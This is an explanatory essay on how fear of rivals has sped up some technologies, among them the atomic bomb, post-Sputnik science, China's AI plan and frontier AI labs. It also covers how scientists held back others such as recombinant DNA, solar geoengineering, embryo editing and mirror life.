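Back-propagation, the method that revived neural networks, came from outside the expert-systems boom. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to use it to train networks with several layers. The computer compares the network's answer with the correct one, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. It changes each weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats this for many examples.

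Leading AI textbooks of the time ignored neural networks or dismissed them in a sentence or two. Psychology and engineering departments did much of the research, and companies with a practical need also paid for it. Bell Labs trained networks to recognise digits using handwritten postcodes from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 its technology was in commercial machines that read cheques.

The slump may have helped the field a little. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that AI became more varied once researchers lost faith in the dominant methods. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* says that the cheap computers that displaced expert systems later gave neural networks the computing power they needed.

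In 2012, Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever combined these developments in AlexNet, a network with many layers that ran on graphics chips. These chips do many calculations at once and were fairly cheap because people bought them for video games. In an image-recognition contest called ImageNet, AlexNet easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years.

Everyone in the field could see how large the improvement was, because all the entries faced the same test. Other neural networks soon won contests in recognising traffic signs and screening molecules for possible drugs. Google, Facebook and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on research teams and acquisitions. By 2024, other papers had cited the AlexNet paper more than 150,000 times. Software packages also let programmers use the new methods without understanding them in detail. The same training methods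 worked on many problems, whereas expert systems had needed new handwritten rules for every subject.

### What the earlier setbacks cost

The dispute in the 1960s may explain only part of the 43-year gap between *Perceptrons* and AlexNet. Researchers knew how to train networks with several layers for the last 26 of those years, but for much of that time they lacked enough data and computing power. A commenter on *The Perceptron Controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that neural networks could not have succeeded 20 years earlier because the necessary chips would have cost too much. If that is right, more money in the 1970s might have produced back-propagation sooner without bringing AlexNet forward by nearly as much. Better-funded researchers might also have found ways to manage with less computing power, though, so the dispute probably caused some delay.

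The expert-systems boom probably did little to make AlexNet arrive sooner either. It mainly sped up work on a method that researchers later abandoned in the best systems. The software and some of the research remained useful after the winter, but few of the boom's gains led towards today's frontier models.

### Whether the present boom must end the same way

Senator compares the expert-systems boom with the present one and describes three ways a boom can end. It can end in disillusionment, when the technology cannot meet expectations, as happened with expert systems. It can end realistically, with excitement declining slowly as people learn what the technology is good for. Or it can end in an "explosion", when the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. Senator expects and hopes for the realistic ending but does not rule out the explosion.

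The case for disillusionment with AI has weakened. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, the last part of a series in Communications of the ACM, argued that language models only imitated reasoning. The columnist changed a word or two in a famous probability puzzle, and ChatGPT kept giving the usual solution even when it was absurd. That was a fair criticism of a 2024 chatbot, but the AI systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 can't have done it by repeating familiar answers.

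Businesses also use AI much more widely than they ever used expert systems. Senator cites a finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, but Stanford's AI Index records fast revenue growth, which suggests that many customers found uses that worked.

Revenue can grow quickly and still be too small to repay the investment. Communications of the ACM observes that investors often lose money even when they are right about a technology. European investors paid for far too many American railways in the nineteenth century. Cisco, which makes internet equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. By early 2025 it had higher sales and profits than in 2000 but was no longer among the 50 most valuable companies.

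A financial crash could therefore slow AI down even if the technology didn't fail. It might do so faster than the cuts of the late 1980s did, because frontier companies depend on investors to pay for ever more compute, while a neural-network researcher in the 1990s could continue with a few students and modest computers. After a crash, new owners might rent out the data centres cheaply. But chips become outdated much faster than railway tracks, so a long slump would waste more of what the boom had paid for.

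## Cases in which fear sped a technology up

In the 1980s, fear of Japan's Fifth Generation project led governments in the United States and Europe to give AI researchers more money. Fear of a rival has led to funding for much larger efforts in other fields. Some of the people most worried about AI itself have founded companies to build it.

### The fear of a German atomic bomb

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium nuclei by firing neutrons at them. This process, called fission, releases energy. If it also releases two or more neutrons, these can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which could run a power station or destroy a city.

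The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared such a weapon for years and did not want Germany to get it first. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes Szilard's attempt in early 1939 to stop physicists from publishing their results. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to keep the credit for their discoveries, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

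Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, disliked the idea but agreed to go along with the majority. Two prominent British physicists supported it. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused because they doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement and needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. An American news release had also wrongly credited a Washington laboratory with their main result, so they thought the secret was already out.

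On 22 April 1939, Joliot's team published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research programmes.

Szilard then tried to get the American government to act. In August he helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt about the danger of a German bomb. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, reports that Roosevelt approved uranium research in October because he would not risk Hitler alone having such a weapon. But the first government money, in February 1940, was only $6,000. Private foundations paid for most of the work in 1939 and 1940.

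In July 1941, a British committee codenamed MAUD estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would be enough for an enormous explosion. It also concluded that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years. Two American reviews that year had been much vaguer. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's war research, took the British findings to President Roosevelt in October. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December, and by spring 1942 the American bomb project had plenty of money.

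Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the total cost through 1945 at $1.89 billion, more than 300,000 times the first payment. About 84% went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the material for the bombs. Research and the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the weapons, together received less than 8%.

Fear of Germany was almost certainly one cause of this spending, judging by letters and memos from the time. In June 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton warned Bush that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. (Compton ran one of the project's main laboratories and wanted it to move faster, so the warning also suited him.) But Szilard and his friends were already very frightened in 1939, when the government spent nothing on the problem. The MAUD report offered a specific plan with a weight and a date, and American entry into the war made the plan urgent.

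The fear of a German bomb was largely mistaken. Popp and Reed conclude that German scientists never worked out how an atomic bomb would function, and that nobody asked them for the information needed to decide whether to build one. According to Houghton, Americans believed Germany was well ahead until intelligence in 1944 showed otherwise. The American project continued anyway, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos after it became clear there was no race with Germany.

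Szilard's campaign for secrecy eventually succeeded too. In spring 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi reluctantly kept the result secret. Later that year, German scientists measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. In June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit began persuading American journals to let a committee of scientists check papers on fission before publication.

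Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Germany put so little effort into a bomb that publication might have made no difference. Even so, the fear that sped up nuclear research in the United States also made it harder in Germany.

### Sputnik and American science

In October 1957, the Soviet Union put the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The same kind of rocket could carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research at American universities, records that Congress more than tripled the foundation's budget, from $40 million in fiscal year 1958 to $134 million in 1959.

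Some of this increase would probably have happened anyway. The foundation's budget had grown about 50% a year, from $3.5 million in 1952 to $40 million in 1958. At that rate it would have reached $134 million in 1961, which would mean Sputnik brought the money forward by two years. The National Science Board's *Golden Age of Growth* also gives a budget of $40 million for 1957, so growth seems to have stalled just before the launch, and the gain was probably larger than two years. The increase also lasted, and by 1968 the budget was nearly $500 million.

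The National Defense Education Act of 1958 paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and school teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* recounts that Carl Elliott, who helped write it, had wanted federal scholarships since entering Congress almost ten years before Sputnik. But the U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act* says the Senate had strongly resisted federal aid to education for decades. After the launch, Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk, suggested presenting an education bill as a defence measure. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, this was meant to improve the bill's chances, and its sponsors renamed it accordingly. Fear of the Soviet Union seems to have won votes for a law that its supporters already wanted.

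Congress also created the space agency NASA in 1958. Popular Science's *NASA almost never existed* disputes the usual story that Sputnik immediately created broad support for a civilian space agency, and gives some of the credit to skilful politics.

More money for research does not guarantee faster progress. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied 257 large changes in American research funding between 1947 and 2019. They excluded 46 made in response to recessions, inflation or similar short-term problems. The rest had other motives and included the creation of NASA after Sputnik. Increases in civilian research funding led to more patents, more researchers and more doctorates in science and engineering. They also raised productivity, meaning how much businesses produce from a given amount of labour and capital, but this effect became clear only after eight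 years or more. Increases in military research funding had no clear effect on productivity within 15 years.

In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) studied only the space race and found that NASA's spending increased manufacturing in space-related industries but had only modest effects on the wider economy. Fear can therefore greatly speed up the feared technology without doing much for other technologies.

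### AlphaGo and China's national AI plan

In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many people trace the plan to AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol in March 2016. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, writes in TVO's *China* that AlphaGo's victories became the country's "Sputnik moment" for AI.

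However, the State Council had already named AI as one of 11 priority areas in its "Internet+" policy of July 2015, eight months before the match. In May 2016, ten weeks after the match, the government published a three-year plan for AI. It presented the plan in the opening lines as a way of carrying out the 2015 policy (*“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The government promised state funding, large computing clusters for deep learning, and support for self-driving cars and robots. It aimed for Chinese AI to match the international level overall by 2018, with several world-leading companies.

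AlphaGo therefore can't have given Chinese officials the idea of a national AI policy, but it may have made them more ambitious. Their goals in the 2017 plan extended much further into the future and included leading the world in AI. According to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*, two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats played a role in the plan. This is the most direct evidence for the claim, but the professors were anonymous and did not say how large the role was.

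In Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race*, the researcher Jeffrey Ding calls the 2016 match a watershed because people all over China watched it. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, jumped afterwards. The jump shows public interest, which may or may not have influenced officials.

AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the world's best player, in May 2017. That match came too late to have started China's planning, since the premier had already promoted AI in his annual report to the legislature in March. The US government had published reports on AI strategy in late 2016, which gave Chinese officials another reason to respond.

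Even AlphaGo's influence may not have come entirely from fear. Lee writes that people in Beijing's technology district took its victories as both a challenge and an inspiration.

### Google after ChatGPT

ChatGPT threatened Google's main business because people could ask a chatbot questions they would otherwise type into a search engine. Google already had much of the technology. In 2017 its researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, and in 2021 the company had announced a conversational model called LaMDA. Google had been slow to offer LaMDA to the public, partly because false or offensive answers could damage its reputation.

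Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and in December it released the first Gemini models.

Fear of ChatGPT almost certainly made Google release a chatbot sooner, since Google had left a similar system largely unreleased for well over a year. It's harder to tell whether fear also made Google's models improve faster, because Google was already building very large models before ChatGPT came out. It had announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, in April 2022.

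Capital spending at Alphabet, Google's parent company, hardly rose at first, going from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, but it reached $52.5 billion in 2024. These totals include offices, so spending on AI computers may have started to rise earlier. By 2024 Google could also see how many people wanted to use AI, so excitement probably explains part of that year's increase.

### The American response to DeepSeek-R1

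DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, the chip maker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, and President Donald Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

Some of the supposed responses came too early for R1 to have caused them. Microsoft had announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres, the day after R1 came out. Trump ordered officials to write a national AI plan on 23 January, before the stock market reacted.

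Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward because of R1. OpenAI released its reasoning model o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had already said two weeks earlier that it was coming soon.

R1 may have done more to change the kind of models American companies released. On the day o3-mini came out, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The US government's AI plan, published in July, also encouraged open-weight models.

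R1 did not lead to a surge in US public funding for science. *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, contrasts the spending after Sputnik with Trump's proposals to cut the National Science Foundation by 56% and the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40%. More than a year after R1, the Stimson Center's *Reverse Sputnik* (2026) described the United States as cutting back on research while China expanded its own.

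The proposed cuts show that a government can fear a rival without spending more on science. The cuts had other political causes, so they aren't evidence that fear of DeepSeek led the government to pull back. American officials also had less reason to pay for frontier AI because private companies were already doing so. The big technology companies spend more than $200 billion a year on research, according to Marginal Revolution.

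### Whether warnings helped create the leading laboratories

In the cases so far, people mostly feared that somebody else would get ahead. Several founders of AI laboratories were also afraid of AI itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned since the early 2000s that a very capable AI could destroy humanity. In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, but other evidence supports some of his claims.

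DeepMind's founders met the investor Peter Thiel through a 2010 conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to organise, and Thiel became an early backer. Co-founder Shane Legg said in 2011 that AI was the greatest risk of the century. But scientific ambition mattered at least as much. Co-founder Demis Hassabis had wanted to build general AI for years and hoped to use it to solve other scientific problems.

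OpenAI's founders feared both AI and Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May, he emailed Elon Musk that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with others that December. The email was private until Musk's later lawsuit, so Altman did not write it to impress the public.

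Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* (2025) reports a related account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He says that Hassabis planned to get well ahead in building AGI and then use the lead to make it safe, but that Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever did not trust him with so much power and ruined the plan by starting a competitor. Kokotajlo was not at OpenAI when it began. Emails from the lawsuit support his account of the distrust, although a well-known one about an "AGI dictatorship" dates from 2017, nearly two years after the company's founding.

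Former OpenAI employees, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, started Anthropic in 2021. The company has said that one major reason it exists is that safety researchers need to study frontier models. To study them, it had to build them itself, which added another strong competitor. In the University of Chicago race model, an extra competitor can make every company move faster.

The main counter-argument is that others would have built the same systems slightly later and with less concern for safety. The academics who made AlexNet did not need warnings about AI to motivate them, and Google invented the transformer. Later developers would also have made up some of the delay because they would have started with better chips, though they might have had less time to study each generation of models.

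Part of this argument is convincing, but the delay might not have been slight. Google was slow to release LaMDA, so without OpenAI, the public excitement and the investment that followed might have come a year or more later. Better chips would not have fully made up for this, because money from the AI boom paid for much of the improvement in AI chips.

Whether the founders' concern for safety made up for any acceleration depends on how differently they behaved from the companies that would have taken their place, which nobody can observe. The evidence that warnings contributed to OpenAI's founding is fairly strong, but we can only guess how much sooner frontier AI arrived as a result.

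### Attention hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) gives a general reason why warnings can backfire. Drawing attention to a particularly powerful idea or information can create a risk, which he calls an attention hazard, even if it is already public. Someone looking for a way to gain power or do harm has countless possibilities to consider, and a warning about the most dangerous ones shortens the search.

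Trying to hide an idea can have the same effect, because a rival who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Flyorov may not have changed much, since Soviet spies had already obtained British plans, but he made his guess without reading any secret documents.

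The French paper of April 1939 is a less clear example because it reported new measurements and also drew attention to a known possibility.

Bostrom's own work may have created an attention hazard in AI. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* argued that the first machine far more intelligent than people could determine humanity's future. Musk and Altman both recommended the book in the year and a half before they founded OpenAI. Readers who accept its argument have reason to be careful, but also to want to build such a machine before anyone else does.

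This does not mean people should stop giving warnings. The same book also persuaded people to work on AI safety, and officials can't limit a danger they have never heard of. Bostrom hopes that investigating serious risks usually reduces them, but accepts that it sometimes may not. A warning probably does the most harm when it describes how much power a technology would give its owner but offers no realistic way to control the technology.

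### When fear speeds up research

Fear of a rival had little effect on American nuclear research until somebody produced a believable plan. People also need access to money to act on their fear. Google's managers could reorganise the company within months, whereas Szilard had to persuade a president and then wait two years. Congress could act quickly after Sputnik because it already had a science agency to expand and an education bill that its sponsors wanted to pass.

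Better information about a rival might reduce the pressure to hurry, but the American bomb project suggests that this happens slowly. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that Germany was not seriously building a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied that he could not rely on this conclusion while any definite possibility remained. An AI company or government that fears a rival's secret project could reason the same way, and it is hard to prove that a secret project does not exist.

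Fear of a technology itself can speed up research when the people who fear it believe nobody can stop it. They may then decide that their best option is to build it first or help someone they trust do so. Altman reasoned this way in his email to Musk. Szilard did something similar in 1939, when he sought secrecy in the spring and then government support in the summer.

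## Technologies that scientists themselves held back

Szilard's plan for secrecy failed in 1939 because one team in Paris would not join it. In 1974, molecular biologists asked one another to stop certain experiments, and apparently everyone stopped. Scientists have since tried to hold back research on cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight, on changing the genes of future children, and on bacteria made of mirror-image molecules.

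### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Some feared that bacteria carrying a gene for cancer or antibiotic resistance might escape from a laboratory and spread. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*.

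According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), one early gene-copying experiment both increased scientists' fears and encouraged entrepreneurs.

In April 1974, Berg led a committee of leading researchers. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* lists its three recommendations: a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to draft safety rules, and a conference. The moratorium covered only two kinds of experiments: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and copying DNA from animal viruses. The committee asked scientists to think carefully before copying DNA from animals, but did not ask them to stop.

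*Science* published the request on 26 July 1974. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed that the research should go ahead under strict rules.

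The NIH issued those rules in June 1976. They matched the precautions to the suspected danger in two ways:

- **Physical containment** had four levels. At P1, ordinary good laboratory practice was enough. A P4 laboratory needed airlocks, sealed cabinets and sterilised waste.
- **Biological containment** relied on weakened bacteria. At the level called EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the added DNA going outside laboratory conditions.

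Copying genes from most mammals, for example, required a P3 laboratory and EK2 bacteria. The rules banned a few kinds of experiment outright.

At first the rules bound only scientists with NIH money. Other federal agencies then adopted them, and most companies chose to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that on the day the rules came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT. The council later allowed the work with some extra safeguards.

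The expected dangers didn't appear. By 1978, officials had found the original rules unnecessarily restrictive, and the NIH relaxed them several times over the next few years.

### How much the pause cost

The moratorium lasted seven months, and 23 months passed between the letter in *Science* and the NIH rules. Some work waited longer because it needed weakened bacteria, called EK2 strains, that nobody had yet made. The NIH approved the first one at the end of 1976.

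Research on tumour viruses probably lost the most time. Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, wanted to test whether the precautions were necessary by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and measuring the danger to mice exposed to the bacteria. The precautions delayed this experiment because it required a maximum-containment (P4) laboratory, and the reassuring results came out only in 1979.

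The rules also affected the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978, a Harvard team travelled to a British military laboratory to get the containment required for work with human DNA. The start-up Genentech, founded in 1976, avoided this requirement by assembling the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. It announced success in September 1978, and American regulators approved the product in 1982.

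The moratorium did no obvious damage to the field, which grew into a large industry within a decade. But a delay of several months across the whole field could easily have gone unnoticed, because there is no good field to compare it with, as there was for stem cells with RNA interference. The evidence fits a short pause in a few kinds of experiment, a delay of up to about four years in the most restricted ones, and little lasting effect on growth.

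### The long reluctance to study solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight into space. The best-known proposal is to spray fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do.

Geoengineering is an old idea. In SRM360's *Different Takes*, a collection of experts' reflections, the political scientist Ina Möller points out that in 1965 advisers to the US president suggested scattering reflective particles over the oceans. The US National Academy of Sciences discussed several methods in 1992. Yet few scientists worked on them, partly for fear that a possible technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions. The climate scientist Govindasamy Bala, who began simulating geoengineering in 1999, remembers that even talking about it was taboo. When Ben Kravitz entered the field in 2007, he read every paper that had ever been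 published on it, which took him a couple of days.

In 2006, Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, argued in the journal *Climatic Change* that scientists should study cooling the Earth with particles in the stratosphere. The journal printed six critical commentaries beside his essay. Crutzen hoped nobody would ever need the method, but he thought governments' response to climate change had been grossly disappointing. In *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering via albedo modification* (2017), Crutzen and Lawrence, one of the commentators, wrote that research had been very limited before the early 2000s and that several large national and international projects followed the essay.

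AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that papers on geoengineering increased more than twentyfold within two years of the taboo being broken. It cites Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering*, but their counts don't show this:

| Period | Solar geoengineering papers | All climate-engineering papers |
|---|---|---|
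| 1990–2007 | 16 in total | 21 in 2007 alone |
| 2008 | 15 | 72 |
| 2013 | 49 | 153 |

The total rose 3.4-fold from 2007 to 2008, but most of the new papers were about removing carbon dioxide from the air, not reflecting sunlight. For solar geoengineering, even the most generous comparison falls short. The 15 papers published in 2008 are about 17 times the 1990–2007 average of less than one a year. That average is too low a starting point, because several of the 16 papers from those years came out in 2006.

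The increase was still large, but Crutzen probably didn't cause all of it. Carbon removal had faced no comparable taboo, yet papers on it surged at the same time. Möller notes that American and British institutions were already holding workshops on geoengineering in 2003 and 2004. *A bibliometric analysis of climate engineering research* (Belter and Seidel, 2013) also found a dramatic increase over five years, but its broader search included 114 papers from 2004 to 2007 that Oldham and colleagues had not counted. Most were about oceans, soils and farming, so including them would make the later jump in the total look smaller.

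### Experiments outdoors

Most of this research takes place on computers. Three planned outdoor experiments ended early, for different reasons:

- In 2012, British researchers planned to spray water from a hose held up by a balloon one kilometre high. Campaigners objected, but SRM360's *Outdoor SRM Experiments* attributes the cancellation to the discovery that two of the researchers had a patent on related technology.
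- Harvard researchers proposed a project called SCoPEx in 2014, to release a few kilograms of particles in the stratosphere. Indigenous Sami leaders opposed a 2021 test of the equipment in Sweden, which would have released nothing. Harvard ended the project in March 2024.
- In April 2024, University of Washington researchers began spraying sea salt from an old aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. The city council, which had not known the full scope of the experiment, stopped it within about two months.

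Talati (2025) observes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* that SCoPEx would have released less material than an ordinary plane flight, so its direct effects can't explain the opposition. Many opponents objected to what the experiment might lead to.

Public funding has since resumed, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £56.8 million on 22 projects. As of August 2026, ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* listed five outdoor experiments, including one in Canada that has been thickening sea ice since January. Most of the others were in early planning, and the British sea-spray tests will not begin before 2028.

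Private companies have moved with less scrutiny. Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particle, announced in October 2025 that it had raised $60 million. Marcus's *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* describes this as the largest investment ever in such a company. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported that Stardust planned to run its first outdoor experiments as early as April 2026. A United Nations agreement discourages large-scale use of geoengineering but does not explicitly forbid small commercial tests.

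A smaller firm, Make Sunsets, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits" to the public. According to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026), it had 13 months of cash left in December 2026, so entering a field that scientists avoid does not guarantee a profit.

Talati worries that opposition to open experiments pushes research into private companies or the military, and says some scientists are considering being less transparent. This would be a harmful kind of displacement, though Stardust's founders say worsening climate change motivated them.

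The taboo on geoengineering has weakened considerably. A few years ago, hundreds of researchers signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of solar geoengineering research. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on intervening in the climate, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

### Gene-edited babies

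Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an early embryo. The person who develops from that embryo can pass the change, including any mistakes, to their children and grandchildren, whereas edits to a patient's blood cells are not inherited.

CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, made gene editing fairly easy in the 2010s. At an international summit in 2015, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court later revealed that a third gene-edited child had been born.

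Researchers around the world condemned He Jiankui, and China jailed him for three years for "illegal medical practices", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on making edited babies, perhaps for five years. In 2020, an international commission instead set out conditions under which such editing might be acceptable. No treaty followed, but Hunt (2026), in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*, reports that 70 countries have laws against such editing.

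He Jiankui's experiment shows that professional disapproval may not stop one determined person working largely in secret. Nobody else has publicly reported the birth of a gene-edited baby since, but it's hard to tell whether that is because of the norm against it, his prison sentence or the limits of the technology. The original CRISPR method can cause large unintended changes in embryos, including the loss of a whole chromosome.

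That technical obstacle is getting smaller. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and two studies in 2026 used it to edit human embryos much more precisely. The biologist Amander Clark, who was not involved, told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered editing embryos a "non-starter".

Several companies have tried to revive the idea of editing embryos. *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025) described two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics has since closed because of a conflict between its founders, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One of those founders, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics, which tests gene editors on cells from donated embryos. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, shut down in late 2025.

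Congress bars the US drug regulator from considering experiments with edited embryos. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) reports that Tie hopes to gather enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. Many scientists remain opposed. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge fears that a company in a hurry will make a mistake that sets the whole field back. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue for at least ten more years without heritable editing.

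### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA almost entirely from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

In 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Kate Adamala and John Glass, who build synthetic cells, started work on a mirror cell at about the same time. They now want such work to stop, as they explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*.

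In December 2024, they and 36 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice mirror bacteria. Viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect them. If mirror bacteria found enough food, they might spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe.

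Nobody has observed a mirror organism, so all of this is a prediction. Asimov Press's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. The scientists thought building a mirror organism was at least a decade away.

Their warning has had some practical effect. Several American funders have said they won't pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and the signatories don't believe anyone is pursuing it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Scientists have held conferences on the subject in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The US National Academies held a workshop on the science and possible rules for the steps leading towards mirror bacteria.

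Governments have done less. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported that US government documents had mentioned "mirror organisms" and that the White House might be preparing restrictions. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is still no established way to decide which research to restrict. This matters because mirror molecules could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but some methods for making them would also help somebody build a mirror cell.

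In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States seek joint restraint with China and promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. They worry that someone might reject the warnings or want mirror bacteria as a weapon. The warning could therefore become what Bostrom called an attention hazard, but they think secrecy is impossible because the materials and skills are so widespread.

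### How a professional taboo works

A taboo can slow research without a formal ban. If senior scientists disapprove of a subject, students expect that working on it will hurt their careers, and reviewers hesitate to fund it. With few studies, the subject still looks speculative or dangerous, which seems to justify the disapproval. AI Impacts describes this cycle in geoengineering, where opponents of experiments pointed to the lack of evidence on safety, but scientists lacked it partly because opponents had stopped experiments.

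Such norms are easier both to maintain and to break in a small research community. One eminent person can change what colleagues consider respectable, as Crutzen seems to have done. Berg's committee had similar influence in favor of restraint, because its members were asking others to give up experiments that the members themselves wanted to do.

The four cases differ in ways that probably affected how long restraint lasted:

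| Case | When restraint began | Who could do the work | Profit in sight | Who enforced the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Soon after the first experiments | A small but fast-growing number of laboratories | Large | Colleagues, then the NIH |
| Solar geoengineering | Decades before any serious test | Many climate modellers; for small releases, anyone with a balloon | Small until governments might pay | Colleagues, campaigners and local authorities |
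| Heritable editing | Before the method was safe, but not before someone could use it | Probably hundreds of groups with skills in gene editing and access to embryos | Uncertain, possibly large | Courts, regulators and colleagues |
| Mirror life | At least a decade before anyone could build it | Nobody yet | Little | Colleagues and funders |

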